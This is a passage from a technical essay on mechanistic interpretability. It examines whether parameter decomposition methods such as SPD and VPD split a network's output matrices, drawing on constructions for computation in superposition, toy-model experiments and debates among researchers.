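The matrix E_tᵀ extracts the circuit's inputs from the stream, and V_t copies each of the circuit's neurons onto several neurons of the large network. Circuits share neurons, but each circuit has its own term, and the terms sum exactly to W_in. Suppose the large network has M neurons per layer and a stream of D dimensions, each circuit has m neurons per layer and d stream dimensions, and k circuits are on at once. Up to logarithmic factors, the large network can hold about MD/(kmd) circuits. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold only M/m.

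Some of the mathematics in that post was wrong, because noise builds up too quickly over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects it by assigning neurons differently, and the weights are still a sum over circuits. Each circuit neuron is now copied onto S network neurons, and any two circuits share at most one of the network neurons that hold copies of a given circuit neuron. The network reads a circuit neuron's value by averaging its S copies, so if S is 6, an active circuit can leak at most a sixth of its signal into another circuit.

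The ReLU then removes most of the leakage. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that an inactive circuit outputs zero even if its inputs are slightly noisy. Neurons used only by inactive circuits stay off, as neurons 2 to 5 do in the pentagon, so they don't pass their noise to the next layer. Without this suppression, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each and D the width of the large network. That factor is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network.

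With the suppression, the network can hold up to about D²/(z²d²) circuits if z of them are on at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits therefore grows in proportion to the D² weights in a D-by-D matrix, which agrees with the SPD author's ceiling. A layer can merely store far more features than this, since that number can grow exponentially with D.

Few neurons are on at any time in this construction, whereas in GPT-2 about 20 percent are. Linsefors and Bushnaq don't consider this a contradiction, because neurons that are on can also suppress noise. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant when x is above 1, where both neurons are on, so small changes in x there have no effect.

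*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up post, tested the construction with hand-written weights. It put 557 circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit was four neurons wide and rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own angle, but only when a switch variable was on. The circuits would have needed 2,228 neurons if they had not shared any. Each circuit's 4-by-4 matrix has rank three, so the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix contained 1,671 rank-one pieces, apart from a correction for average interference.

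The network worked for a few layers. With one circuit on, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three on at once, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The errors eventually turned on neurons that should have been off, which let more noise through and turned on more neurons.

One of the researchers says in the comments that the construction works as predicted if T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At these sizes, that allows 250 circuits, which would fit on 1,000 neurons without sharing any. If the same threshold holds for wider networks, 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 such circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. So the advantage of superposition may only appear in wide layers. In the same post, Bushnaq says that early decompositions of models like GPT-2 Small rarely even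 produce more rank-one pieces than a layer has neurons.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a noise-free construction for networks that use exactly one circuit at a time. The construction divides each layer into blocks of neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The data start in block i. A large negative bias turns off every block in the next layer except j, so the data can only move to j, and the layer after that sends them back to i. Each pair has its own connecting weights, so eight blocks are enough for 64 circuits.

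Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of this network, with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, to show that having more circuits than neurons doesn't guarantee more subcomponents. The eight circuits that start from the same neuron share a read direction, so their pieces sum to one rank-one matrix. This matrix is needed whenever any of the eight circuits is in use, and its importance penalty is the same as that of the eight separate pieces.

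VPD's extra penalty on frequent use breaks the tie in favor of more pieces. A subcomponent that is fully needed n times in a batch adds about n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty, before averaging. One piece needed 800 times adds about 7,700, while eight pieces needed 100 times each add about 5,300 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their language model, where some subcomponents seemed to do unrelated jobs depending on whether their reading was strongly positive or strongly negative.

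### How much interference the test tolerates

In the pentagon and the ten-neuron example, unneeded pieces add exactly zero to the neurons that are on. In the noisier constructions they add a little, so the number of useful pieces depends on how much the ablation test allows the output to change.

Suppose 2,500 unneeded pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to the input of a neuron that is on. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.01 × √2500 = 0.5. SPD's random masks change this total by about 0.29 (root mean square), which does little harm if the neuron's proper input is, say, 5. But an adversary that removes the negative contributions and keeps the 1,250 positive ones raises the total to 12.5. The gap widens in larger networks because the adversarial total grows in proportion to the number of pieces, while the random total grows only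 with its square root.

If the test allowed such an adversary, all 2,500 pieces would count as needed, and splitting the matrix into one piece per circuit would gain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such a test would be too strict. They would intuitively regard a decomposition that leaves out the inactive circuits as valid, because those circuits contribute only uncorrelated noise.

But random masks alone are too lenient. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random. As a compromise, they evaluate decompositions with an adversary that must use the same mask values for every input in a batch. A mask tuned to the noise on one input then has little effect on the others, where the same pieces contribute with different signs. If the signs in the example are independent across inputs,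 the best shared mask for raising the total raises it to an average of only about 1.0 over 100 inputs and about 0.1 over 10,000.

A shared mask still exposes a decomposition that is wrong in the same way on every input. For example, the earlier split of 5I into full-strength pieces needs a filler, and a single mask that removes only the filler makes every output 1.5 times its correct size.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a practical reason for sharing masks. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents on every input, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text. Even if it did, the edited model would misbehave only on that text.

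Training works differently, because finding new masks for every batch would take too much compute. VPD keeps a separate set of adversarial masks for each place in the batch and each position in the text, carries them over from one batch to the next, and updates them three times per batch. Because the texts keep changing, these masks can't fit the noise of a single input. Bushnaq and colleagues say this method takes less compute but is less principled. They use fresh shared masks for evaluation to check that the training adversary has not got stuck.

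The test may also be too strict because VPD ablates rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them into components only afterwards. If an inactive circuit consists of two subcomponents whose contributions cancel, the adversary can keep one and remove the other, which would be impossible if the circuit were ablated as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

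Bushnaq and colleagues' language-model decomposition withstands only a limited adversarial search, even with shared masks. They measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. On a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens, it was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Each mask applied to the whole batch, so noise on individual inputs is unlikely to account for all of the divergence. Some of the subcomponents marked as unneeded probably matter, and they suspect that much better robustness is achievable.

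They have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest that the ablations researchers want to perform should rarely fail on the inputs those researchers care about. By this standard, a description that leaves out thousands of tiny contributions is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", and they think the much shorter description is usually worth the small loss of accuracy.

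## What the toy-model experiments found

Two families of toy network provide evidence about undivided matrices. In the first, researchers inserted an identity matrix by hand, so they knew exactly what it did. In the second, the network learned its own output matrix, and nobody was sure beforehand how it should split.

### The inserted identity matrix

The first family comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. A matrix W squeezes a list of features into a smaller space, its transpose Wᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) expands them again, and a bias b and a ReLU finish the job:

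output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network learns to reproduce its input. Each feature is zero 95 percent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one network with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. They also trained a version of each with an identity matrix I in the middle, making the output ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). The identity matrix doesn't change the computation, but gives SPD one more matrix to decompose.

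In all four networks, SPD split W into one piece per feature. The pieces pointed in the same directions as the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their average lengths were within about 3 percent of the columns' lengths. APD's pieces for the two networks without an identity had been about 10 percent too short.

For the identity matrix, SPD used only two of its 20 subcomponents in the small network and ten in the larger one. This brought the total to 7 pieces in the small network and 50 in the larger one, as Bushnaq and colleagues had predicted. APD failed to find the right pieces when the identity matrix was present.

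The ReLU that follows the identity and Wᵀ in these networks doesn't make extra pieces possible, as a later ReLU did in the earlier pentagon example. Suppose the columns f_i of W form a regular pentagon and only feature i is on. Output neuron i fires, and a piece u vᵀ of the identity adds (f_i · u)(v · f_i) to its input. This is zero only if u or v is at right angles to f_i. Any direction in the plane is at right angles to at most one of the five features, so each piece is unneeded for at most two features and needed for at least three. Three pieces would therefore have at least nine uses over the five single-feature inputs, whereas two pieces can cover the same inputs with eight.

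SPD gave the right answer by its own criteria, with plenty of spare capacity. This is a good check that the method works as designed, but we can learn much less from it about trained networks, because the researchers chose a matrix for which a correct method could hardly have returned anything else.

### The compressed-computation network

The second family is more interesting because the output matrix is learned. Its one-layer version is the larger toy network from the earlier sections, with 100 input features, 50 ReLU neurons and a stream of 1,000 dimensions. Each feature is on 1 percent of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed matrix places the features in the stream, and its transpose reads the outputs back. For a feature with value x, the target is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the MLP only has to add ReLU(x), but for twice as many features as it has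 neurons.

The trained network treats all 100 features about equally and spreads each one over several neurons. The obvious solution would instead give each neuron to one feature and ignore the other 50 features.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the pieces of W_in matched this arrangement by calculating how much each neuron contributes to each feature. The contribution is how strongly the feature drives the neuron through W_in, multiplied by how strongly the neuron drives that feature's output through W_out. The contributions calculated from SPD's pieces closely matched those from the original network for all 100 features. When the researchers switched on a single feature at 0.75, only that feature's piece of W_in had a high importance.

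Bushnaq and colleagues had no firm expectation for W_out. It could have held one mechanism per feature, each carrying one result back to the residual stream, or been a single map like the inserted identity. A single active feature made many of SPD's 50 subcomponents important, so they concluded that the subcomponents form one component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix.

Their charts show only positive inputs. A negative input should have a ReLU of zero, so few neurons should fire and W_out should receive little input. With these settings, about 61 percent of inputs contain no positive feature. "Always on" therefore probably overstates how often W_out's pieces are active, and it is safer to say they switch on together.

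For the same kind of network, APD had instead split W_out into 100 pieces that roughly matched the features, and the APD paper treated this as the correct structure. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom had worked on APD, now think the split was a mistake caused by a badly chosen top-k, the preset number of components that APD keeps active. This could happen if top-k allowed only about one component per active feature. There would then be no room for a shared component that nearly every input needs, so APD would have to divide the shared matrix among the features.

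They support this diagnosis with indirect evidence. Some of APD's components partly represented a second feature, while SPD's did not, and SPD's neuron contributions were closer to the original network's. They also say that SPD's answer fits a then-unpublished mathematical theory of computation in superposition. These are reasons to prefer SPD's decomposition overall, but they don't directly test whether W_out has one part or a hundred.

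### Two and three layers

Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed networks that learn the same task but have their neurons divided among two or three MLP blocks. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

| MLP blocks | Features | Neurons | Subcomponents available per matrix | Components in the W_in matrices | Subcomponents in the W_out matrices, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
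| 2 | 100 | 25 + 25 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 102 | 17 + 17 + 17 | 500 | 102 | 51 |

In the larger networks, SPD had 400 or 500 pieces available for W_in and still found one component per feature, with each component using neurons in every block. This rules out the possibility that it had found 100 pieces of W_in only because no more were available. The output matrices again split into one subcomponent per neuron.

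All the output subcomponents were important for every feature tested, so Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them into a single component that spans the blocks. This grouping is only weak evidence that the subcomponents work together, because any two matrices that are in use whenever a feature is on end up in one component.

The results are also less tidy than in the one-layer network. They vary with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the pieces' neuron contributions are systematically slightly larger than the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why but suspect the training settings.

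### The weight of the penalty

How finely SPD splits W_out depends on how heavily it penalizes importance. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network at several penalty strengths and plotted the importance of every subcomponent for each feature.

When the weight was too small, several pieces of W_in were important for the same feature. With the chosen weight, 0.00001, each feature had its own piece of W_in, and W_out had 50 pieces. When the weight was too large, W_out split into about one piece per feature, much as it had under APD. Many of these pieces also had small importances for other features, the main importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction got worse.

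A made-up example shows why a heavy penalty has this effect. The penalty in this experiment is the sum of the squared importances. Fifty pieces with an importance of 1 give a penalty of 50. A hundred pieces, one with an importance of 0.7 and the rest with 0.1, give a penalty of about 1.5. If the penalty has enough weight, that reduction outweighs considerable damage to the output.

There are reasons to reject the heavy setting that don't depend on how many pieces it produces. Bushnaq and colleagues advise that a decomposition should lose almost no performance and that at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and the heavy setting does badly on both counts. These reasons matter because turning up one setting can apparently split W_out into a hundred pieces, which seems to count against the claim that it is a single map.

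Their more troubling suggestion is to insert an identity matrix into a language model and check that SPD recovers it as one high-rank component, as a guide to choosing the settings. That is reasonable for someone who already accepts that a linear map should stay whole, but a researcher who tunes SPD this way can't then use an undivided matrix as independent evidence that it should.

The splitting later turned out to be largely an artefact. SPD's importance function was supposed to stop at zero, but it kept a slope of 0.01 below zero to preserve the training signal. A raw prediction of −20 therefore became an importance of −0.2, and the random mask could fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1. A negative mask adds a piece's effect with the sign reversed instead of removing it. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues had thought negative masks were harmless, because a piece with no influence on the output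 can usually be scaled below zero without changing the output either.

VPD keeps the training signal but holds the masks at zero or above. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting under a heavy penalty "largely disappears" with this change. In the post announcing the paper, they attribute the original result to a "math bug". They also note that the extra pieces had appeared when they raised the penalty, not when they made more subcomponents available, so this was never quite the feature splitting that transcoders show.

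The correction makes the finding that W_out stays undivided more convincing, because it now depends less on one well-chosen number. The qualifier "largely" still leaves some splitting unexplained, and the correction includes no new piece counts.

### A flaw in the training task

More seriously, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the compressed-computation network doesn't really compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

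The case for computation in superposition had rested on the network's error. Ignoring the ReLU of an active feature gives a mean squared error of 1/6, so a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50 averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reaches about 0.06, which seemed to show that it was sharing its neurons more effectively.

Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the slight overlap between the random feature directions. Each output picks up a little of every other active feature from the stream, typically about 3 percent of its value. The targets contain no such leakage. The MLP therefore has two jobs, to compute ReLU(x) and to cancel the leakage, and its real target is

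ReLU(x) + Mx

where M, which they call the mixing matrix, holds the corrections. They dropped the stream, trained a plain MLP directly on this target and got the same behaviour. That let them change M while leaving the ReLU task alone.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution. With random matrices for M, the error at first fell almost linearly as M grew, then rose again for large M. Another experiment tested the APD paper's suggestion that the stream merely helped training along. A network was trained with the mixing matrix and then trained further on clean targets. The error immediately jumped to the level of the simple solution or above it, so the network had not learned a better way to compute the ReLUs.

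A rough calculation shows how an extra job can make the task easier. For values spread evenly around zero, the best linear approximation to ReLU(x) is x/2, so the linear part of the MLP's target is ½I + M. Fifty neurons can supply at most 50 of its 100 dimensions, so the network has to drop the rest. All directions matter equally if M is zero, but a nonzero M makes some matter more than others, and the network can drop the ones that matter least. This agrees with measurements by Bhagat and colleagues, who found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50-dimensional space where M has positive eigenvalues and so adds to ½I instead of subtracting from it.

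The researchers have not fully worked out the network's algorithm. They built weights by hand from a factorization of the mixing matrix, and these also beat the simple solution, but the trained network did better and its weights looked different.

### What is left of the evidence

SPD is meant to describe whatever a network does, so its decomposition of W_out could still be correct. If much of what the MLP computes is a linear correction that involves all the features, a single shared map is a natural description. But the experiment was supposed to show what happens to W_out when a network computes more functions than it has neurons, and this network probably doesn't. There is also no independently known mechanism to compare the pieces with, so the disagreement between APD and SPD over W_out can't be settled that way.

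The split of W_in into 100 pieces is not evidence for the original interpretation because, by the earlier linear algebra, W_in would split this way whatever the network did with the features afterwards. The two- and three-layer networks learn the same task with the same kind of random embedding, so the criticism probably applies to them too. In an online discussion of the SPD paper, one of its authors accepted the criticism and agreed that the model was a weaker test than they had hoped.

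The identity-matrix results still hold because those networks have no stream or mixing matrix. They are the clearest evidence that SPD does not split a linear map, but also the least surprising.

Another group has since built a better test. They removed the stream and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, an idea that came from a comment by Bushnaq. This penalizes large errors much more, so ignoring half the features is no longer a good strategy. The resulting network handles all 100 features about equally well and assigns each one to between five and seven of its 50 neurons. The group plans to try parameter decomposition on it.

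With the earlier split of W_out into one column per neuron, turning on one feature in that experiment should require only the five to seven columns of its own neurons, because the other neurons output zero. If SPD instead returned 50 pieces that are all needed together, it would have missed a much sparser decomposition that satisfies SPD's rules.

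## The view that one undivided map is the correct answer

SPD's developers think it is correct to leave these matrices undivided. They argue that a method should return one map wherever the network uses a matrix as one map, because splitting it further would describe parts that the network doesn't have.

The fullest defence of this view is in the comments on the LessWrong post where Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD. A commenter objected that SPD had revealed nothing about W_out in the compressed-computation network. An SPD author replied that the method returns a single linear map only if the network really uses the matrix that way, in which case it should return one. The replies are almost certainly Bushnaq's, because their author admits to a mistake in *Circuits in Superposition*, and Bushnaq is the only one of SPD's three authors who also wrote that post.

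Stefan Heimersheim agrees about the simplest case, the matrix 5I, but is unsure whether the weights of trained networks generally divide into mechanisms that add up. A ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing one mechanism can shift the neuron's firing threshold for another mechanism.

Heimersheim credits Bushnaq with two arguments about an extreme version of the simple case, in which 100 million features pass through a 2-by-2 matrix. The first is about what a researcher can remove from the matrix, and the second is about how long a description of the matrix should be.

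### Removing one feature out of 100 million

In a mechanistically faithful decomposition, removing a piece corresponds to a change in the network's own weights. For a 2-by-2 matrix with 100 million features, no such change removes just one feature. If adding a matrix Δ to the weights erased the output for one feature and left the outputs for the others unchanged, Δ would have to map all the others to zero. Any two of them that lie along different lines span the plane, so Δ would map every vector to zero, including the feature it was supposed to erase.

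This argument doesn't assume that the pieces sum to the original matrix. Heimersheim distinguishes two requirements using a network with three mechanisms, A, B and C. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that some setting of the weights runs A and B without C, that another runs A alone, and so on. Parameter linearity adds that removing C always means subtracting the same weights. The 2-by-2 matrix doesn't even meet the weaker requirement, mechanistic faithfulness.

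Allowing some error doesn't help in two dimensions. The obvious way to erase a feature from 5I is to make the matrix output zero along that feature's direction and leave its output along the perpendicular direction unchanged. If the 100 million features point evenly around the circle, this changes the output for two thirds of them by at least half the output's original length.

In a wide linear layer, the argument against one piece per feature depends on the ablation test removing nearly all the features at once, which means dropping thousands of pieces together. Removing a single feature would have little side effect. In 768 dimensions, erasing one direction from the identity matrix changes the output for a random other feature by only about 3.6 percent. But the side effects accumulate. Erasing 77 random directions changes the output for the remaining features by about 32 percent, and erasing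 768 independent directions leaves no output.

The commenter asked whether SPD would split a rotation or a reflection, given that it doesn't split the identity. It shouldn't in the exact linear case. Undoing the rotation or reflection turns any decomposition of it into a decomposition of the identity with the same read directions, so each input needs the same pieces in both decompositions.

Bushnaq sees no reason to want a split when the network applies one linear map to the whole space of features. A split would make sense if the network performed a different computation on each feature. In the toy network with the inserted identity, leaving the identity matrix whole loses little, because it only passes the features on and all five still appear in the decomposition as the columns of the first matrix. Erasing the third column removes the third feature from everything that follows.

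The same reasoning can apply to an MLP block. If W_in splits into one piece per circuit, the decomposition already contains the circuits before W_out is considered. A researcher can find what a circuit writes to the stream by multiplying its neurons' activity by W_out. The result is an activation, however, and no piece of W_out corresponds to it.

### Four numbers or 100 million entries

Description length has been part of parameter decomposition from the start. The full title of the APD paper includes the words "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length". The host reads the title out in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors.

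A 2-by-2 matrix has four weights, which take 128 bits at 32 bits each. Listing a 32-bit angle for each of 100 million features takes 3.2 billion bits, or 400 megabytes. Even naming the feature that is on for a given input takes 27 bits.

Information theory gives a stronger version of this argument. *Circuits in Superposition* notes that specifying each operation a network carries out takes some minimum number of bits in its weights. A matrix that stores 128 bits can't specify 100 million independent operations, even if each one takes only one bit. The outputs for any two features along different lines determine the outputs for the rest. In the example of 5I, the third feature is −f₁ − f₂, so once we know that the matrix multiplies the first two features by five, its effect on the third adds no information.

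The ceiling of one circuit per weight, which Bushnaq gave in the SPD discussion, follows from the same limit.

Counting stored numbers can't be the whole argument, though, because it would also be an argument against splits that SPD's developers accept. In the compressed-computation network, W_in has 50,000 weights. Its 100 pieces each have a read vector of 1,000 numbers and a write vector of 50, for a total of 105,000 numbers, about twice as many as the matrix. The split is worthwhile because an input with one active feature needs only one piece, or 1,050 numbers.

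For a 2-by-2 matrix, splitting saves nothing even on a single input, because the two vectors of one rank-one piece already contain four numbers. In a wide layer, splitting could shorten the description for each input if each active feature needed only its own piece. For example, a 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 weights, while one piece takes 1,536 numbers, so the description for an input with ten active features would take about 15,000. But by the earlier trace argument, those ten pieces couldn't reproduce the output without the others.

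The information limit is also loose for W_out in the 67-million-parameter transformer. The matrix's 2.4 million weights can specify a separate write vector for each of 3,072 neurons, which is enough for many different read-outs. The extreme example shows that a list of features can be far longer than the map they pass through, but it doesn't show whether a particular W_out contains separate parts.

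Both arguments also rest on the assumption that the weights are the thing to explain. In a section heading of their VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues ask what kind of description should have minimum length. Four numbers are enough to describe the matrix, but a description of the information it passes to the next layer has to include whichever features the reader wants to follow.

### Counts that grow with the dictionary

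Because of feature splitting, the number of units a transcoder uses depends partly on the size of its dictionary, the set of units the researcher makes available. That number therefore isn't a reliable count of what the network contains. In the extreme case, a transcoder could assign one unit to each training input and memorise the outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD has the same problem. They decomposed their language model four times, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many available subcomponents as in their main decomposition. The main decomposition had 38,912 across 24 weight matrices, so the four runs ranged from about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens.

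The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. Reconstruction quality and the number of subcomponents used per token also stayed about the same, so VPD did not keep the count down by producing a worse decomposition.

For comparison, they trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units. Some replaced each MLP layer separately, while others had units that could write to several layers. Almost every unit was alive in both kinds at both sizes, so the number of live units grew roughly in line with the dictionary. A geometric check confirmed that the larger transcoders mostly divided existing features more finely and did not add new ones.

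Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for VPD and SPD in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories, despite extensive searches over the training settings. VPD left most of the extra capacity unused even though its penalty on frequently used subcomponents favors dividing broad pieces into narrower ones, which makes the result more impressive.

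The flat count shows that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available, but it can't show that VPD has found the right number. Singular value decomposition also returns the same number of pieces however many a researcher allows, because it stops at the rank. A method that wrongly merged separate mechanisms could produce an equally flat count. Even the smallest VPD run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the experiment tests the effect of spare capacity and gives little evidence about the right number.

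The count also covers the whole decomposition, and it could stay flat whether W_out was one map, a few hundred separate parts or something in between, as long as extra capacity didn't change the answer. The experiment supports the view that an undivided matrix isn't just the result of choosing too few subcomponents. To decide whether the pieces of a particular matrix belong together, we need to look at when the network uses them.

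A method could avoid feature splitting by never splitting anything. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, without a requirement of simplicity, one could declare the whole model a single component. VPD's rank-one pieces and frequency penalty guard against this, so a matrix counts as one map only if its pieces are still needed together despite the pressure to separate them.

Some parts of a network may be in use almost all the time. In one attention layer of the language model, VPD found two subcomponents that are causally important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. One belongs to the query matrix and the other to the key matrix, which together determine how much each token attends to earlier ones. The pair directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads (parallel units within the layer). When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens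 fell sharply, while ablating most other query subcomponents had little effect. So a subcomponent that is nearly always active can have a specific, recognizable function. But each of these two has only rank one, so they aren't evidence that a high-rank matrix should stay whole.

### Why separate read-outs are noisy

The arguments so far concern how to describe a linear map once we know the network uses one. Bushnaq also predicts that networks will tend to use W_out as one linear map. Bushnaq expects W_in to be a sum of many separate circuits, but mostly doesn't expect W_out to be a sum of separate read-outs, because separate read-outs add a lot of noise for little benefit.

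Bushnaq didn't always think this. The 2024 construction in *Circuits in Superposition* built both matrices as sums over circuits. Its output matrix was:

W_out = Σ_t (1/r) E_t w′_t V_tᵀ

V_tᵀ adds up the r copies of each circuit neuron, and dividing by r gives their average. The circuit's output matrix w′_t then computes the circuit's result, and E_t writes it along the circuit's own directions in the stream. So W_out has one read-out for each circuit.

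Linda Linsefors found the problem. In the discussion of SPD, Bushnaq credits Linsefors with the correction and says that the 2024 post still contains the faulty W_out. A commenter under that post, probably Linsefors, reports the same noise as the original calculation for a single layer, but too much growth from one layer to the next. The commenter adds that Bushnaq had suggested a different arrangement that seemed to work. Bushnaq and Linsefors published that arrangement in *Circuits in Superposition 2* on June 30, 2025, and the original post received a correction notice in August.

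The noise comes from circuits sharing neurons, as a rough calculation from the formula shows. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and 25,000 circuits of four neurons each, and each circuit neuron has six copies, there are 600,000 copies in total, so every neuron in the layer serves 60 circuits. When one circuit is on and its neurons all have the value 1, it turns on 24 neurons, each of which also feeds the read-outs of 59 other circuits. W_out therefore writes about 1,400 unwanted contributions to the stream, each a sixth of the size of a full neuron's contribution.

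If those contributions point in unrelated directions and the circuits' output matrices preserve length, their sum has a length of about √1,400/6, or 6.2. The wanted output has a length of 2, so the noise is about three times as large as the signal. In general, the ratio is about √(Tm/M) for T circuits of m neurons in a layer of M. Adding copies doesn't reduce the ratio, because the leaks get smaller but more numerous. By definition, a network that computes in superposition has more circuit neurons than real ones, so the ratio is always above 1.

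This noise is tolerable in one layer. If the stream has 10,000 dimensions and each circuit reads four of them, the active circuit picks up only about 2 percent of the total noise, which is about 6 percent of its signal. But all the other circuits read from the stream too.

Linsefors and Bushnaq explain that when a circuit is off, its activations go to zero, but its weights are still part of the matrix. Those weights can pick up noise and pass it on, so the noise in later layers depends on the total number of circuits, not just the number that are active.

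Each layer of their corrected construction has a single square matrix followed by a ReLU, and there is no stream. For T circuits of width d, z of them active, in layers of width D, the noise suppression described earlier keeps the error in an active circuit at layer l to about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²). Without it, the error would grow by the earlier factor of √(Td/D) per layer. With the numbers above and one active circuit, the noise relative to a signal of 1 is roughly as follows, ignoring constant factors.

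| Layer | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

In the corrected construction, a ReLU directly follows the matrix that averages each circuit's copies and applies its weights. An ordinary MLP block has no ReLU between W_out and the stream, so separate read-outs would add their leakage directly to the stream. The network could instead use W_out to carry the neurons' values into the stream by one fixed map, and leave the separate circuit computations to the next W_in, which has a nonlinearity after it. The stream then wouldn't need 25,000 overlapping sets of directions, one for each circuit's result.

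This alternative is cleanest if the stream has at least as many dimensions as the MLP has neurons, since W_out can then carry every neuron's value without loss. In the 67-million-parameter transformer, W_out has to fit 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions. Suppose a fifth of the neurons are on, as in GPT-2, with similar values, and W_out sends each one along a random direction. When reading a single neuron back from the stream, the interference would then be about 0.9 times as large as the neuron's own value. Averaging over copies would reduce this, but a single global map has noise too. *Circuits in Superposition 2* says that its results extend to networks with a stream if the circuits are arranged differently from the 2024 version, but it doesn't work through that case.

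### From constructions to trained networks

The noise calculation shows that one way of building W_out is inefficient. It doesn't prove that gradient descent will avoid that method, or that a trained network has the kind of circuits the construction assumes. *Circuits in Superposition* warns that real networks probably don't work exactly like its construction, which was designed to make proofs easy, and that real data may not be sparse in a way that encourages networks to learn such circuits.

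Linsefors has some preliminary evidence that training responds to noise. In toy networks with one computational layer, circuits settled on small sets of neurons only after Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer would receive. The theory predicts this, because a circuit that uses fewer neurons lets in less noise. But Linsefors describes the work as unfinished and thinks the squared-error loss was probably the wrong choice for encouraging superposition. The experiments also concern how circuits connect to neurons, and don't directly test whether W_out has separate read-outs.

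*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It studies a toy network trained on the Universal-AND problem (computing the logical AND of many pairs of inputs). The trained network learned dense circuits, whereas the paper notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights (nearly all zero or negligible). Linsefors's experiments suggest that a lack of noise could produce this difference, but it could also mean that training finds solutions the theory doesn't cover.

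SPD's result for the one-layer compressed-computation network has the same problem. The largest errors in the corrected construction don't appear until the second layer, so a network with a single computational layer has little need to control them. The undivided W_out in this network therefore can't confirm that networks leave the matrix whole because doing so controls noise between layers.

The prediction also depends on interference being mostly harmful. The commenter in the SPD discussion expected networks to arrange overlapping features so that the interference helps, since real data have a lot of structure to exploit. Bushnaq agreed that the arrangement matters but denied that interference between circuits could be helpful in general. If it were, Bushnaq would take that as strong evidence that superposition is the wrong description of the network.

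Researchers at Anthropic lean towards a similar view of interference weights, the connections that arise only because features overlap. In the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they write that these weights probably matter much less than the real ones, though they aren't fully convinced. They suggest that whether researchers can analyse a whole network's mechanisms at all may depend on whether they can ignore interference weights.

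Bushnaq's prediction can be checked in a trained language model. If W_out is a global linear map, most of its alive subcomponents should be causally important on most tokens, whatever the text is about, but if it is a collection of separate read-outs, only a small fraction of them should be causally important on each token.

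## The view that an undivided output layer is a failure

SPD's most persistent critic on LessWrong first doubted that the method does anything at all, and blamed the loss term that makes the pieces sum to the original weights. SPD seemed to return the whole linear map when there were more features than dimensions, and a basis you could find with simple algebra when there were fewer. The commenter reasoned that SPD could never do better because a single weight matrix is always a linear map.

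Bushnaq rejected the last step because a nonlinearity after a matrix can make many of its pieces unnecessary. That reason doesn't apply to matrices with no nonlinearity directly after them, which include every W_out.

### One output piece for each computation

The commenter said that if an MLP runs many computations on shared neurons, a good decomposition should split W_in into groups of pieces that read in each computation's inputs, and W_out into matching groups that write each result back to the stream. The two groups for a computation should switch on together, which would let a researcher follow the computation from the stream, through the neurons and back. SPD split only W_in this way, and the commenter took this as a sign that something was wrong.

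The main example was the compressed-computation network. Its W_in reads 100 feature directions from a stream of 1,000 dimensions, which has room for all of them, so the commenter thought this matrix was the easy one. The neurons span only 50 dimensions, and a feature's positive and negative values drive them in two different directions, so the 100 features produce 200 half-lines in that space. W_out has to turn these back into 100 results, and SPD returned W_out as a single block.

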